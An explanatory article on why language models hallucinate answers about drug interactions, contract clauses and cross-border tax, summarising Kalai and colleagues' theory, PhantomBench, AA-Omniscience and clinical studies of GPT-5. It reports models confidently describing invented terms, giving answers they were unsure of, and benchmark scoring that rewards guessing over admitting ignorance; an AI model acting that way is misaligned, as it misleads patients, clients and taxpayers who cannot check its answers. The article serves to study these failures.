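# Hallucinated AI answers about drug interactions, contract clauses and cross-border tax

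## What does it mean for an AI to hallucinate an answer about a drug, a contract or a tax?

An AI hallucination is content that a language model states as fact but that is false or has no support in its sources. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many people now ask them questions they would once have asked a pharmacist, lawyer or tax adviser, such as whether two medicines are safe together, whether a contract allows early exit, or which country may tax a fee from abroad. Acting on a wrong answer can injure a patient, bind a company to terms it did not expect or bring a tax penalty.

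### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the question and the text so far. The software adds one of the more likely tokens and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers first adjust billions of numerical settings until the model's predictions fit a vast body of text, then train it further on examples of good replies.

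The model does not look up facts at any point in this loop. Where the training text covered a point well, the most likely continuation is usually true, and current models answer many specialist questions correctly. If coverage was thin, the same steps produce an equally fluent sentence that may be false. In a review of 21 publications, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Heydari and Alavi (2026) warn that fluency does not guarantee clinical accuracy.

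Retrieval means giving a model documents or search results to answer from, as well as its training. A user who uploads a lease and asks about its break clause is using retrieval, and so is a chatbot that searches the web before it replies. Abstention means replying "I don't know", or similar, instead of giving an answer. The two can be combined. In a 2025 test described by Heydari and Alavi, Sriram and colleagues asked a urology system that could draw on medical documents about "Aadhises", a disease they had made up. The system identified the name as an invention and declined to answer.

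### Five kinds of error

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) includes any misleading medical content that a model generates. Other researchers reserve the word for invented facts, or for conflicts with a source document. Heydari and Alavi point out that these differences make error rates hard to compare between studies. Separating five kinds of error is useful because a reader needs a different check to find each one.

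A fabrication is a claim about something that does not exist. For example, an AI might describe a right to terminate on thirty days' notice under clause 14.3 of a contract that ends at clause 12. Anyone who opens the contract can find the error.

In an omission, the answer leaves out something real and material. For example, a patient lists five medicines, which make ten pairs, and the answer correctly describes nine harmless pairs but leaves out the tenth, which causes bleeding. Every sentence in such an answer may be true, so strictly speaking it contains no hallucination, but it can do as much harm as one, and it gives the reader no false statement to check. Omissions are also common, at least in older systems. Li and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Heydari and Alavi, gave clinical pharmacy problems to eight systems, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three-quarters of the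 systems overlooked contraindications, the conditions under which a patient should not take a medicine.

An AI's answer can be wrong because it states a rule that was once correct but is now outdated. Quartz noted during the 2026 US filing season that the training data of OpenAI's older GPT-4o model end in June 2024. The data therefore contain nothing about the July 2025 tax law, which introduced deductions for tips and overtime pay. Unless the chatbot searches the web, its answer on overtime will describe the earlier law.

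An AI's answer can state a rule that is correct in one jurisdiction but wrong in the user's. For example, an employee in California might ask whether a clause against working for a competitor is binding, and the AI might apply the English test, which depends on whether the restriction is reasonable. California law makes most such clauses void.

Finally, a true statement can come with a false source. An answer may correctly warn that grapefruit juice raises the blood level of some cholesterol medicines, but cite an article that no journal ever published. Sometimes the article exists but deals with another subject. A reader who looks for the source and finds nothing may dismiss a true warning.

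Researchers have written more about the existence of these errors than about their effects. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 272 publications on AI in pharmacy practice that mentioned some risk to patients. More than 70% named inaccurate output, but 68% discussed risks of any kind in two sentences or less. Most of those that mentioned hallucination did not examine what harm it could do.

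### Medicines that interact

A drug–drug interaction is a change in the effect or blood level of one medicine caused by another. Many interactions take place in the liver, where enzymes break medicines down. One enzyme, CYP3A4, breaks down a large share of common medicines, including simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. The antibiotic clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4. When a patient takes both drugs, the body removes simvastatin far more slowly, and its level in the blood rises. High levels of simvastatin can break down muscle, and the debris can damage the kidneys.

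Whether one of these interactions is trivial or dangerous can depend on how much of a medicine's clearing is done by the blocked enzyme. At a steady dose, the average blood level equals the rate at which the medicine enters the blood divided by the rate at which the body can clear it. If one enzyme does a fraction *f* of the clearing and another medicine blocks that enzyme completely, the level rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). The level therefore doubles if the enzyme does half the clearing and rises tenfold if it does nine-tenths.

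One drug can also weaken another. Rifampicin, a tuberculosis medicine, makes the liver produce more of the enzymes that break down the hormones in a contraceptive pill, so the pill may fail. Codeine relieves pain mainly because an enzyme turns part of it into morphine, so a drug that blocks that enzyme makes codeine less effective. Some pairs are dangerous even when neither drug changes the other's blood level. Warfarin and ibuprofen, for example, promote bleeding in different ways. Pharmacists look up such pairs in an interaction checker, a curated database such as Lexicomp that lists known interactions, and their severity, for a given set of medicines.

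### Clauses that depend on other clauses

The meaning of a single sentence in a contract can depend on text many pages away. Suppose a software supplier promises that its liability "will not exceed the Fees, except as set out in clause 11.4". The capital letter marks "Fees" as a defined term, which the parties define elsewhere, perhaps as the sums paid in the previous twelve months rather than over the whole contract. The cross-reference to clause 11.4 may lead to a carve-out, an exception that removes certain cases from a clause's reach. If the carve-out covers data breaches, the supplier's liability for losing a customer's data would have no cap, even though the sentence stating the cap looks complete.

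Governing law, the legal system that the parties choose for interpreting the contract, can change a clause's effect in ways the document does not show. For example, English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its own negligence, even if a clause says otherwise. A summary can therefore repeat a clause word for word and still mislead readers about its effect.

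### Income that crosses a border

A country usually taxes its residents (people who live there, or companies formed or managed there) on their income from anywhere. It also taxes income from sources within its borders, even when a foreigner receives it. When two countries claim tax on the same income, a tax treaty between them may determine which claim takes priority. These treaties divide taxing rights and limit double taxation.

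For example, a UK-resident engineering firm might license a patent to a US manufacturer for $100,000 a year. Because the income has its source in the United States, US domestic law requires the manufacturer to hold back 30% and send it to the government. This is withholding tax, which the payer deducts from a payment, often one sent abroad, before the recipient gets it. If the firm qualifies and supplies the right form, the treaty between the two countries reduces the rate on such royalties to zero, so the manufacturer withholds $30,000 less each year.

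The treaty rate does not apply, however, if the royalty belongs to the firm's permanent establishment in the United States. A permanent establishment is a fixed place of business, such as an office or factory, through which a foreign firm operates, but the exact definition varies between treaties. Treaties that follow the model text of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, count a building site only if it lasts more than twelve months, while those that follow the United Nations model set the threshold at six months. The host country may therefore tax the profits of a nine-month building project under a treaty that follows the UN model but not under one that follows the OECD's.

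### What the fields share and where they part

In each field, the person asking usually cannot judge the answer. Kim and colleagues contrast medicine with settings where users know enough to catch a mistake; patients often do not. In a 2024 poll by KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false in what chatbots told them. Some people also have no professional to check the answers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an analysis of conversations from March and April 2026, found high-stakes questions on medication doses, immigration and debt, and some users wrote that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

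Rare cases also matter most. Most pairs of medicines do not interact seriously, so a chatbot that always answered "safe" would usually be right but useless. The same goes for an AI tool that finds the ordinary clauses in a contract but misses the unusual one. A high average score is weak evidence that a model will catch the dangerous exceptions, and models tend to do worst on facts that were rare in their training text.

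A small detail can also reverse the conclusion. Replacing clarithromycin with azithromycin, a close relative, largely removes the simvastatin problem. The word "except" can undo a liability cap, and three extra months can make a building site taxable. Kim and colleagues observe that medical concepts are so interconnected that a small error can cascade. A mistake about which enzyme clears a medicine, for example, will carry over into the advice on dose and alternatives.

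The fields differ in how soon an error shows, whether anyone can undo it and whether a definitive text exists to check against.

| Field | When an error shows | Whether one can undo it | What one can check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | Often within hours to weeks, though patients may mistake it for illness | Stopping the medicine often helps; a major bleed or organ damage may be permanent | Official product information and interaction checkers, which can disagree on severity |
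| Contract clauses | At a dispute, renewal or exit, often years later | Easily before signature; afterwards usually only with the other party's consent or through a court | The signed contract, read with the governing law |
| Cross-border tax | When a payer, bank or tax authority asks, often years later | Often, by a corrected return, at the cost of interest and perhaps penalties; a missed deadline can be final | Treaties and statutes, which are public but need matching to the taxpayer's facts |

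Contracts have the clearest text to check an answer against, because the asker normally has the whole agreement. Tax also has authoritative texts, but no single page contains the answer, which depends on combining at least two countries' laws with a treaty and facts such as days of presence. Medicines have good references that are quick to consult, but there is little time to consult them. Money is also easier to restore than health, although the taxpayer usually bears the cost. Quartz reminded US filers that they remain responsible for their returns even if a chatbot misled them.

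### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, which draws on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, found that 34% take health questions to chatbots, with 22% seeking information about treatments. Nearly all of these users called the information at least somewhat helpful, but that measures their satisfaction rather than the information's accuracy. Use falls from 44% among adults under 30 to 17% among those aged 65 and over, who on average take more medicines. KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults consulted AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

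According to company data in OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people worldwide bring health questions to ChatGPT every day, and one in four of its more than 800 million regular users does so in a given week. In the United States, seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, when a second opinion is harder to get.

Health Populi's *Consumer adoption of AI for health and self care doubling* (2026) reports a survey by the venture fund Rock Health in which 55% of people who used AI for health had researched prescription drugs or side effects. After using AI, 40% consulted a healthcare provider and 18% adjusted their medications. Gallup estimated in 2026 that AI advice had led 14% of US adults who had recently used AI for health, or about 14 million people, to skip a provider visit in the past 30 days.

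Figures on drug interactions are less reliable. SingleCare, a prescription-discount company, found that 34% of people who had used AI for medication questions had used it to check drug interactions. But it is doubtful that everyone in that group had asked AI about medication, because 23% of them reported none of the listed uses, even though the list included looking up what a medicine is for.

The best evidence on legal questions is British. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, from the law-reform charity JUSTICE, describes a survey of 3,287 people that JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab ran in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the past two years, 16.3% had used a chatbot for help with it. Faulty goods, tenancies and employment came up often, and contracts commonly decide such disputes. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied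 on the chatbot alone, but chatbot users overall were less likely than other people with disputes to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

Bipartisan Policy Center's *Survey of U.S. Taxpayers Who Have Filed* (2026), a poll of 1,200 filers in March 2026, found that 19% had used AI to help prepare their return, more than half of them for the first time. They most often used it to answer questions about tax rules and deductions. Among filers with income from tips or overtime, 39% had used AI, compared with 9% of other filers. The rules for tips and overtime had just changed, so these filers were the most exposed to outdated answers.

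Government Technology reported similar findings from OpenAI, whose figures show four times as many tax queries on ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. The most common themes were earnings and withholdings, filing forms, and investments and retirement. Neither the poll nor OpenAI's list of themes separates out foreign income or treaties, so the number of people who ask chatbots about cross-border tax is unknown.

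## Why do language models invent answers about rare facts?

Language models invent answers about rare facts partly because their training text contains too little information to distinguish true statements from equally plausible false ones. They also do so because most tests used to compare models give more credit for a lucky guess than for admitting ignorance. Four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, make both arguments in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

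One of their examples is Kalai's birthday. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. When asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation without web access, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama all got both the title and the year wrong.

### A minimum error rate for rare facts

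The statistical argument concerns the base model, which is the model before its further training on examples of good replies. Kalai and colleagues start with a task easier than writing, which is to label statements as true or false when half are true and half are plausible but false. Any base model can do this if we count as true every statement to which it assigns a probability above a fixed threshold. The researchers prove that the share of false statements in the model's output is at least about twice the share it mislabels, minus some corrections that are usually small.

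Some statements are easy for a model to judge because they follow a pattern. A model trained on enough English can reject a misspelt greeting that was not in its training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday was missing from the training text, the model cannot work it out from the person's name or other people's birthdays. It can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

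We can estimate how often a model will face a fact missing from its training text with a method Alan Turing devised. The chance that the next item will be new roughly equals the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a training text states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. A base model will still give dates for these people, because the text it imitates usually does, and nearly all the dates will be wrong. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%.

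The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If *s* is 20%, each question has 364 wrong answers and there are a billion examples, the minimum error rate is about 19% minus δ. With a million examples, it is about 8% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate of roughly *s*, so with plenty of data the minimum is close to the best such a model can achieve.

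A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. The theorem uses a weaker property, which holds when the same share of the training text and of the model's own output lies above the probability threshold. The difference between the two shares is δ. Fitting a model to text tends to make δ small, because if a gap remained, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the fit, and training would normally do this. A base model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would imitate the text very poorly.

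### What the argument assumes

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 paper extends it to cover questions and "I don't know" replies. Both versions idealise the training data, and some of the simplifications make the result cautious. For example, the theorem assumes that the text contains no errors and words each fact in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher with real text, which contains mistakes and states facts in many ways.

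The theorem also assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, and these assumptions matter more for drugs, contracts and tax. Many specialist facts are partly predictable. The ending of a drug's name can reveal its class, and treaty rates of withholding tax cluster around a few round numbers. A model may do better on such facts than the theorem implies. An article number in a particular treaty, or the first page of a journal article, is harder to predict, like a birthday.

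The theorem also needs each question to have many wrong answers. "Do these two medicines interact?" has only one, so *m* is 1, the term 2/*m* equals 2 and the minimum drops below zero, which makes it useless as a bound. Kalai and colleagues give a separate bound for multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no option to abstain. With two choices, a model's error rate is at least that of the best true-or-false labeller one could build from models of its type. This bound reflects the limits of a type of model and doesn't predict errors from how rare a fact is.

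*Innovation* (2026) points out that the general form of the 2023 bound weakens as the number of training documents grows. Beyond a limit that depends on how many plausible statements are missing from the text, the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by adding an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over the facts. The basic point about unseen facts still holds, but the predicted rate depends on assumptions that nobody has verified for the training data of current models.

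The theorem also does not show that chatbots must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that would not, which combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Their minimum applies to calibrated base models, and later training can change calibration. OpenAI's data showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and less well calibrated afterwards.

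Language models also make mistakes when the prompt contains the information they need. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", although the word was in the question and has only one. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step before answering, counted correctly. A chatbot that misreads an uploaded contract makes the same kind of mistake. The clause is in the document, so its rarity in the training text is at most part of the explanation.

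Some models also repeat the same false answer instead of making a new guess each time. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 older models, including Llama 3 8B, the same multiple-choice questions in different formats. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, changing the format moved average accuracy by less than half a percentage point, yet the models changed their answers to more than half of the questions. One question described a pregnant woman with symptoms that suggested Lyme disease. The base version of Llama 3 8B switched between treatments when the order of the options changed. The chatbot version chose tetracycline every time, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. Guessing explains the base version's changing answers well, but the chatbot's repeated answer looks more like a misconception picked up in training. Getting the same answer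 to a reworded question therefore doesn't show that the answer is true.

### Why guessing pays

The training that turns a base model into a chatbot could teach it to abstain when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are tested discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Under this rule, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

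The researchers looked at ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale may still rank that response below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still scores zero. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is:

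*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero only when the model's confidence, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. At 60% confidence, the expected gain from being right is 0.6 points and the expected loss from being wrong is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 points. The expected score is therefore −3, so the model should abstain. At 95% confidence, the expected score is +0.5, so it should answer.

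| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 10% confidence | At 60% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual rule) | 0 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | +0.5 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Some exams for people have long used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions because no single way of answering is best for every penalty. If the penalty isn't given, a model has no basis for balancing how many questions it answers against how accurate its answers are. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, since a few specialised hallucination tests would have little effect alongside all the tests that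 reward guessing.

The same arithmetic can set the confidence threshold from the harm of an error. If a wrong answer is *c* times as bad as a right answer is good, the threshold should be *c*/(1 + *c*). Someone who puts that ratio at 99 for a question about a drug combination should want an answer only at 99% confidence. Kalai and colleagues think it impractical to match penalties to real harm, which varies with the problem and the user. Their scheme also treats all errors alike, so a misspelt drug name would be penalised as heavily as a missed fatal interaction.

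Guessing clearly improves a model's score under the usual rule, but it is less clear how much of today's hallucination this causes. The survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists, but the paper reports no experiment in which training with penalties reduced hallucination. A model also needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right before it can follow any threshold. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays despite being told to answer only if it knew, which suggests that the instruction does not provide that estimate.

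### Asking about things that do not exist

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), the most extensive test of whether models abstain when they should, uses 62,411 non-existent concepts: 36,901 technical terms and 25,510 entities such as events, conferences and books. Jung and Gonen made terms by swapping words in real ones or joining parts of words, producing "hemophilia lymphoma", the medicine-like "Clutterine" and the legal term "reversion nullius". They then searched for each candidate in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discarded the 28% whose exact phrase appeared there. A later web search suggested that about 5% of a sample might exist after all, but removing those made little difference to the results.

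The researchers tested 23 models, six on the whole set and the rest on selected parts. They asked the models whether each concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it arose. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the model had abstained in each reply, which included expressing doubt or pointing out a problem with the question. On a sample of 120 replies, its judgements agreed with those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that treated the invented concept as real. The models had no web search in these runs. Jung and Gonen observe that search often leads commercial chatbots to abstain on such questions, though it may help less with rare real terms that return a few results.

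Models often recognised that a term was invented when asked whether it existed, but described it when the question assumed it was real. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, treated 6.3% of invented terms as real when asked if they existed and 41.6% when asked what they meant. These figures come from a subset of 1,060 medical, scientific and legal terms.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "Where did it start?" |
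|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 27.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.1% | 54.8% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.2% |

*Share of invented terms that each model treated as real, from Jung and Gonen.*

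Newer or larger models did not reliably do better. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a higher rate on meanings than the older 2.5 Flash, and Llama's rate on meanings rose from 26% at 8 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) to 51% at 70 billion. Some small models had low rates partly because they abstained indiscriminately. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B were among the models most likely to abstain on common, real concepts too.

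The hallucination rates for questions about meaning probably overstate the danger somewhat. One of the invented medical terms was "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug with known skin reactions, so it is sensible to explain the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole, but the judge would count that answer as a hallucination unless the model added a caveat. Names such as "Clutterine" can't be interpreted this way. All six models tested on the full set had lower rates for this group, which consists largely of single invented words, than for the largest group of medical phrases. When asked about meaning, Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 7.6% for the names and 25.4% for the phrases. The single words may also look less plausible, and Jung and Gonen found that models hallucinated more about invented terms that resembled real language.

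On questions about the meaning of invented legal terms, the six models' rates ranged from 14% to 88%. Training on medical or legal text had mixed results. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, treated 47% of invented medical terms as real, against 90% for the general model. But BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral 7B, did worse than its general counterpart (76% against 67%), and the legal model SaulLM did much worse than Mistral on invented legal terms (90% against 64%). All are small models, and these comparisons average the four types of question. They suggest that specialised training can teach a model a field's vocabulary without teaching it to recognise terms outside what it has learned.

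Few people ask a chatbot about a medicine that does not exist, so the results matter mainly if they predict how models behave on real but obscure subjects. Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models abstained when asked about invented concepts, rare ones (no more than 15 appearances in the document collection) and common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with abstention on rare concepts (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.31 for common ones.

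This is good evidence that models treat rare and non-existent concepts alike, but it does not give an error rate for rare ones, because a model's answer about a rare disease may be right, while any description of an invented disease is false. The comparison also left out legal terms because none in the source list was rare enough.

Even a reply that declines to answer the question can mislead. Jung and Gonen examined 64 such abstentions and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about related subjects. Eleven of these, or 17% of all the abstentions, contained false information. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" happened, Mistral 7B replied that it was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport and gave a date. The sample is small, but readers may be inclined to trust a claim that follows an admission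 of ignorance.

### How far the problem has shrunk

The best models' scores on the AA-Omniscience benchmark have improved sharply in a year. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health and law. Their company, Artificial Analysis, tests models from all the major developers. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in April 2026, with a score of 33, and reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 by September.

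The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. It drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 nevertheless has the top score, 67. The improvement since 2025 is therefore larger than the rise in scores.

Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67 implies that it answers about 12% wrongly and does not fully answer the other 9%. So when it fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, give wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they fail to answer correctly, and they abstain or answer in part on the rest. Wrong answers must therefore make up less than 4% of all their replies.

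That rate should be read alongside accuracy, since a model can get a low one by rarely answering. In September, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the benchmark, at 1%. Conversely, *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination. The net score combines the two measures, but it deducts only one point for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. A model tuned to maximise the net score would answer whenever it was more likely right than wrong, which is reasonable in a quiz but a poor policy for questions about warfarin.

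Developers' own reports show that progress has not been steady. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without outside sources. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

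OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on past ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged mistake. OpenAI warns against reading the results as error rates in everyday use, because the test uses conversations that had already gone wrong.

OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra in September gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the company briefly changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% before restoring the originals. OpenAI attributed such changes to normal variation between test runs and to corrections. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave barely any detail about the hallucination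 test, not even the number of questions. Astra's rate was far lower than Sol's in both sets of figures, so the finding that Astra hallucinates less is more credible than any single percentage.

Both sets of results are compatible with those of PhantomBench because the tests measure different things. AA-Omniscience questions have correct answers, so a model only has to choose between answering and abstaining. A question about an invented medicine or treaty article contains a false premise that the model has to reject. Jung and Gonen did not test Gemini 4, GPT-6 or Claude Fable, so it is unknown how much of the recent improvement carries over to questions with false premises.

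## How often are AI answers about drug interactions wrong?

Paxlovid, a treatment for COVID-19, contains two antiviral drugs, nirmatrelvir and ritonavir. The liver enzyme CYP3A4 normally breaks nirmatrelvir down quickly. Ritonavir blocks the enzyme, so enough nirmatrelvir stays in the blood to fight the virus. But CYP3A4 also breaks down verapamil, a medicine for high blood pressure. If a patient on verapamil starts Paxlovid, verapamil builds up in the blood. Verapamil relaxes blood vessels and slows the heart, so too much of it can lower blood pressure enough to cause dizziness or fainting.

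Researchers at Long Island University reported in December 2023 that ChatGPT had missed this interaction. It answered that there were no reported interactions between the two medicines, according to *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients*, a press release from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists. The question was one of 39 that pharmacists had sent to a drug information service. Blum reports in *Watch out for fake, AI-generated medical information* that ChatGPT gave no answer, or a wrong or incomplete one, to 74% of them. Deseret News (2023) counts 11 of the 29 failures as indirect answers, 10 as inaccurate and 12 as incomplete, so some belonged to more than one group. Paxlovid had reached the market only in December 2021, so ChatGPT's training text may have contained little about it, although doctors had known since the 1990s that ritonavir blocks CYP3A4.

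Newer models are much better at finding known interactions. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 found at least 95% of them in two tests, one covering anaesthetic patients and the other dental patients. In the dental test, it also raised a false alarm in 43% of the cases that needed no action. Because the tests covered these specific groups, they do not show how GPT-5 would answer the question about Paxlovid and verapamil.

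### The main tests

Most researchers grade interactions on the scale used by the interaction checker Lexicomp. Grade A means no known interaction, B no need for action, C monitor the patient, D consider changing the treatment, and X avoid the combination. A model's sensitivity is the share of real interactions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless combinations that it leaves unflagged.

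Tayeb, Barausse and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons*, measured both rates for five models on 500 invented patients who had just had a wisdom tooth removed. Each patient took a painkiller, an antibiotic and a steroid with various long-term medicines. Three oral surgeons graded every case, consulting reference works when needed, and judged that 50 of the 500 required action (grade D or X). The models had to give each case a single grade.

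| Model and test date | Cases needing action that it found (of 50) | False alarms (of 450) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, October 2025 | 50 | 261 | 100% | 42% |
| ChatGPT-5, October 2025 | 49 | 195 | 98% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, October 2025 | 47 | 200 | 94% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner, July 2025 | 44 | 204 | 88% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-Chat, July 2025 | 9 | 0 | 18% | 100% |

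*Results on 500 simulated oral-surgery cases, from Tayeb and colleagues.*

DeepSeek-Chat had the highest overall accuracy, 91.8%, but it missed 41 of the 50 cases that needed action. Answering "no action needed" every time would have scored 90%.

Most of ChatGPT-5's false alarms exaggerated real interactions. Its grade differed from the surgeons' by two or more levels in only nine cases, so in at least 186 of its 195 false alarms, the surgeons had recommended monitoring (grade C) and ChatGPT-5 recommended a change of treatment (grade D). The test could overstate every model's accuracy, because it counted a case as correct if the grade was right, even if the model had based that grade on the wrong pair of medicines.

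In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, Lee, Simon and colleagues (2026) asked the free version of GPT-5 for fuller answers about 40 invented patients due for surgery, each with at least one interaction of grade C or worse in Lexicomp. The 20 published cases list only two or three medicines each. They put every case to the chatbot twice on 5 October 2025, and 76 of the 80 answers (95%) were complete. The marking was strict. One of the four incomplete answers identified the interaction between escitalopram and omeprazole but left out advice on alternatives. Another did not mention that fluoxetine, an antidepressant, affects how the body breaks down methadone.

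Each failure involved a different patient and happened in only one of the two runs, so GPT-5 gave complete answers in both runs for 36 of the 40 patients (90%). Someone who asked only once would have had no sign that a second answer might differ. The test included no patients without interactions, so specificity cannot be calculated.

In September 2025, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues gave GPT-5 the medicine lists of 101 adults in intensive care in Bursa, Turkey, who were taking about eight medicines each (*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, 2026). They asked it to report only interactions of grade D or X and compared its answers with UpToDate, an interaction checker that uses the same grades. GPT-5 produced 726 alerts, about seven per patient. UpToDate graded only 80 of them (11%) as D or X. It graded another 297 as B or C and listed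 no interaction for the remaining 349. GPT-5 reported 59 of the interactions that UpToDate graded D and missed 25, which suggests that it found about 70% of them.

Some of the 349 apparent inventions may come from the study's method. The researchers did not count deliberate combinations, such as two or three blood pressure medicines, as interactions, but did not tell GPT-5 to ignore them.

The paper's headline figures, a sensitivity of 69.8% and a specificity of 52.4%, measure how well GPT-5 told grade D from grade X, not how well it detected interactions. They cover only the 84 patients who, according to UpToDate, had at least one interaction of either grade. The calculation also appears to use GPT-5's grades as the reference instead of UpToDate's. With UpToDate as the reference, the sensitivity is 81.5% (GPT-5 agreed on 44 of the 54 patients UpToDate put in grade D) and the specificity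 is 37% (11 of 30). The paper also reports a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which cannot be right if 84 of the 101 patients had at least one. The counts of individual alerts are more informative than these percentages, but the inconsistencies are a reason to treat the counts with some caution too.

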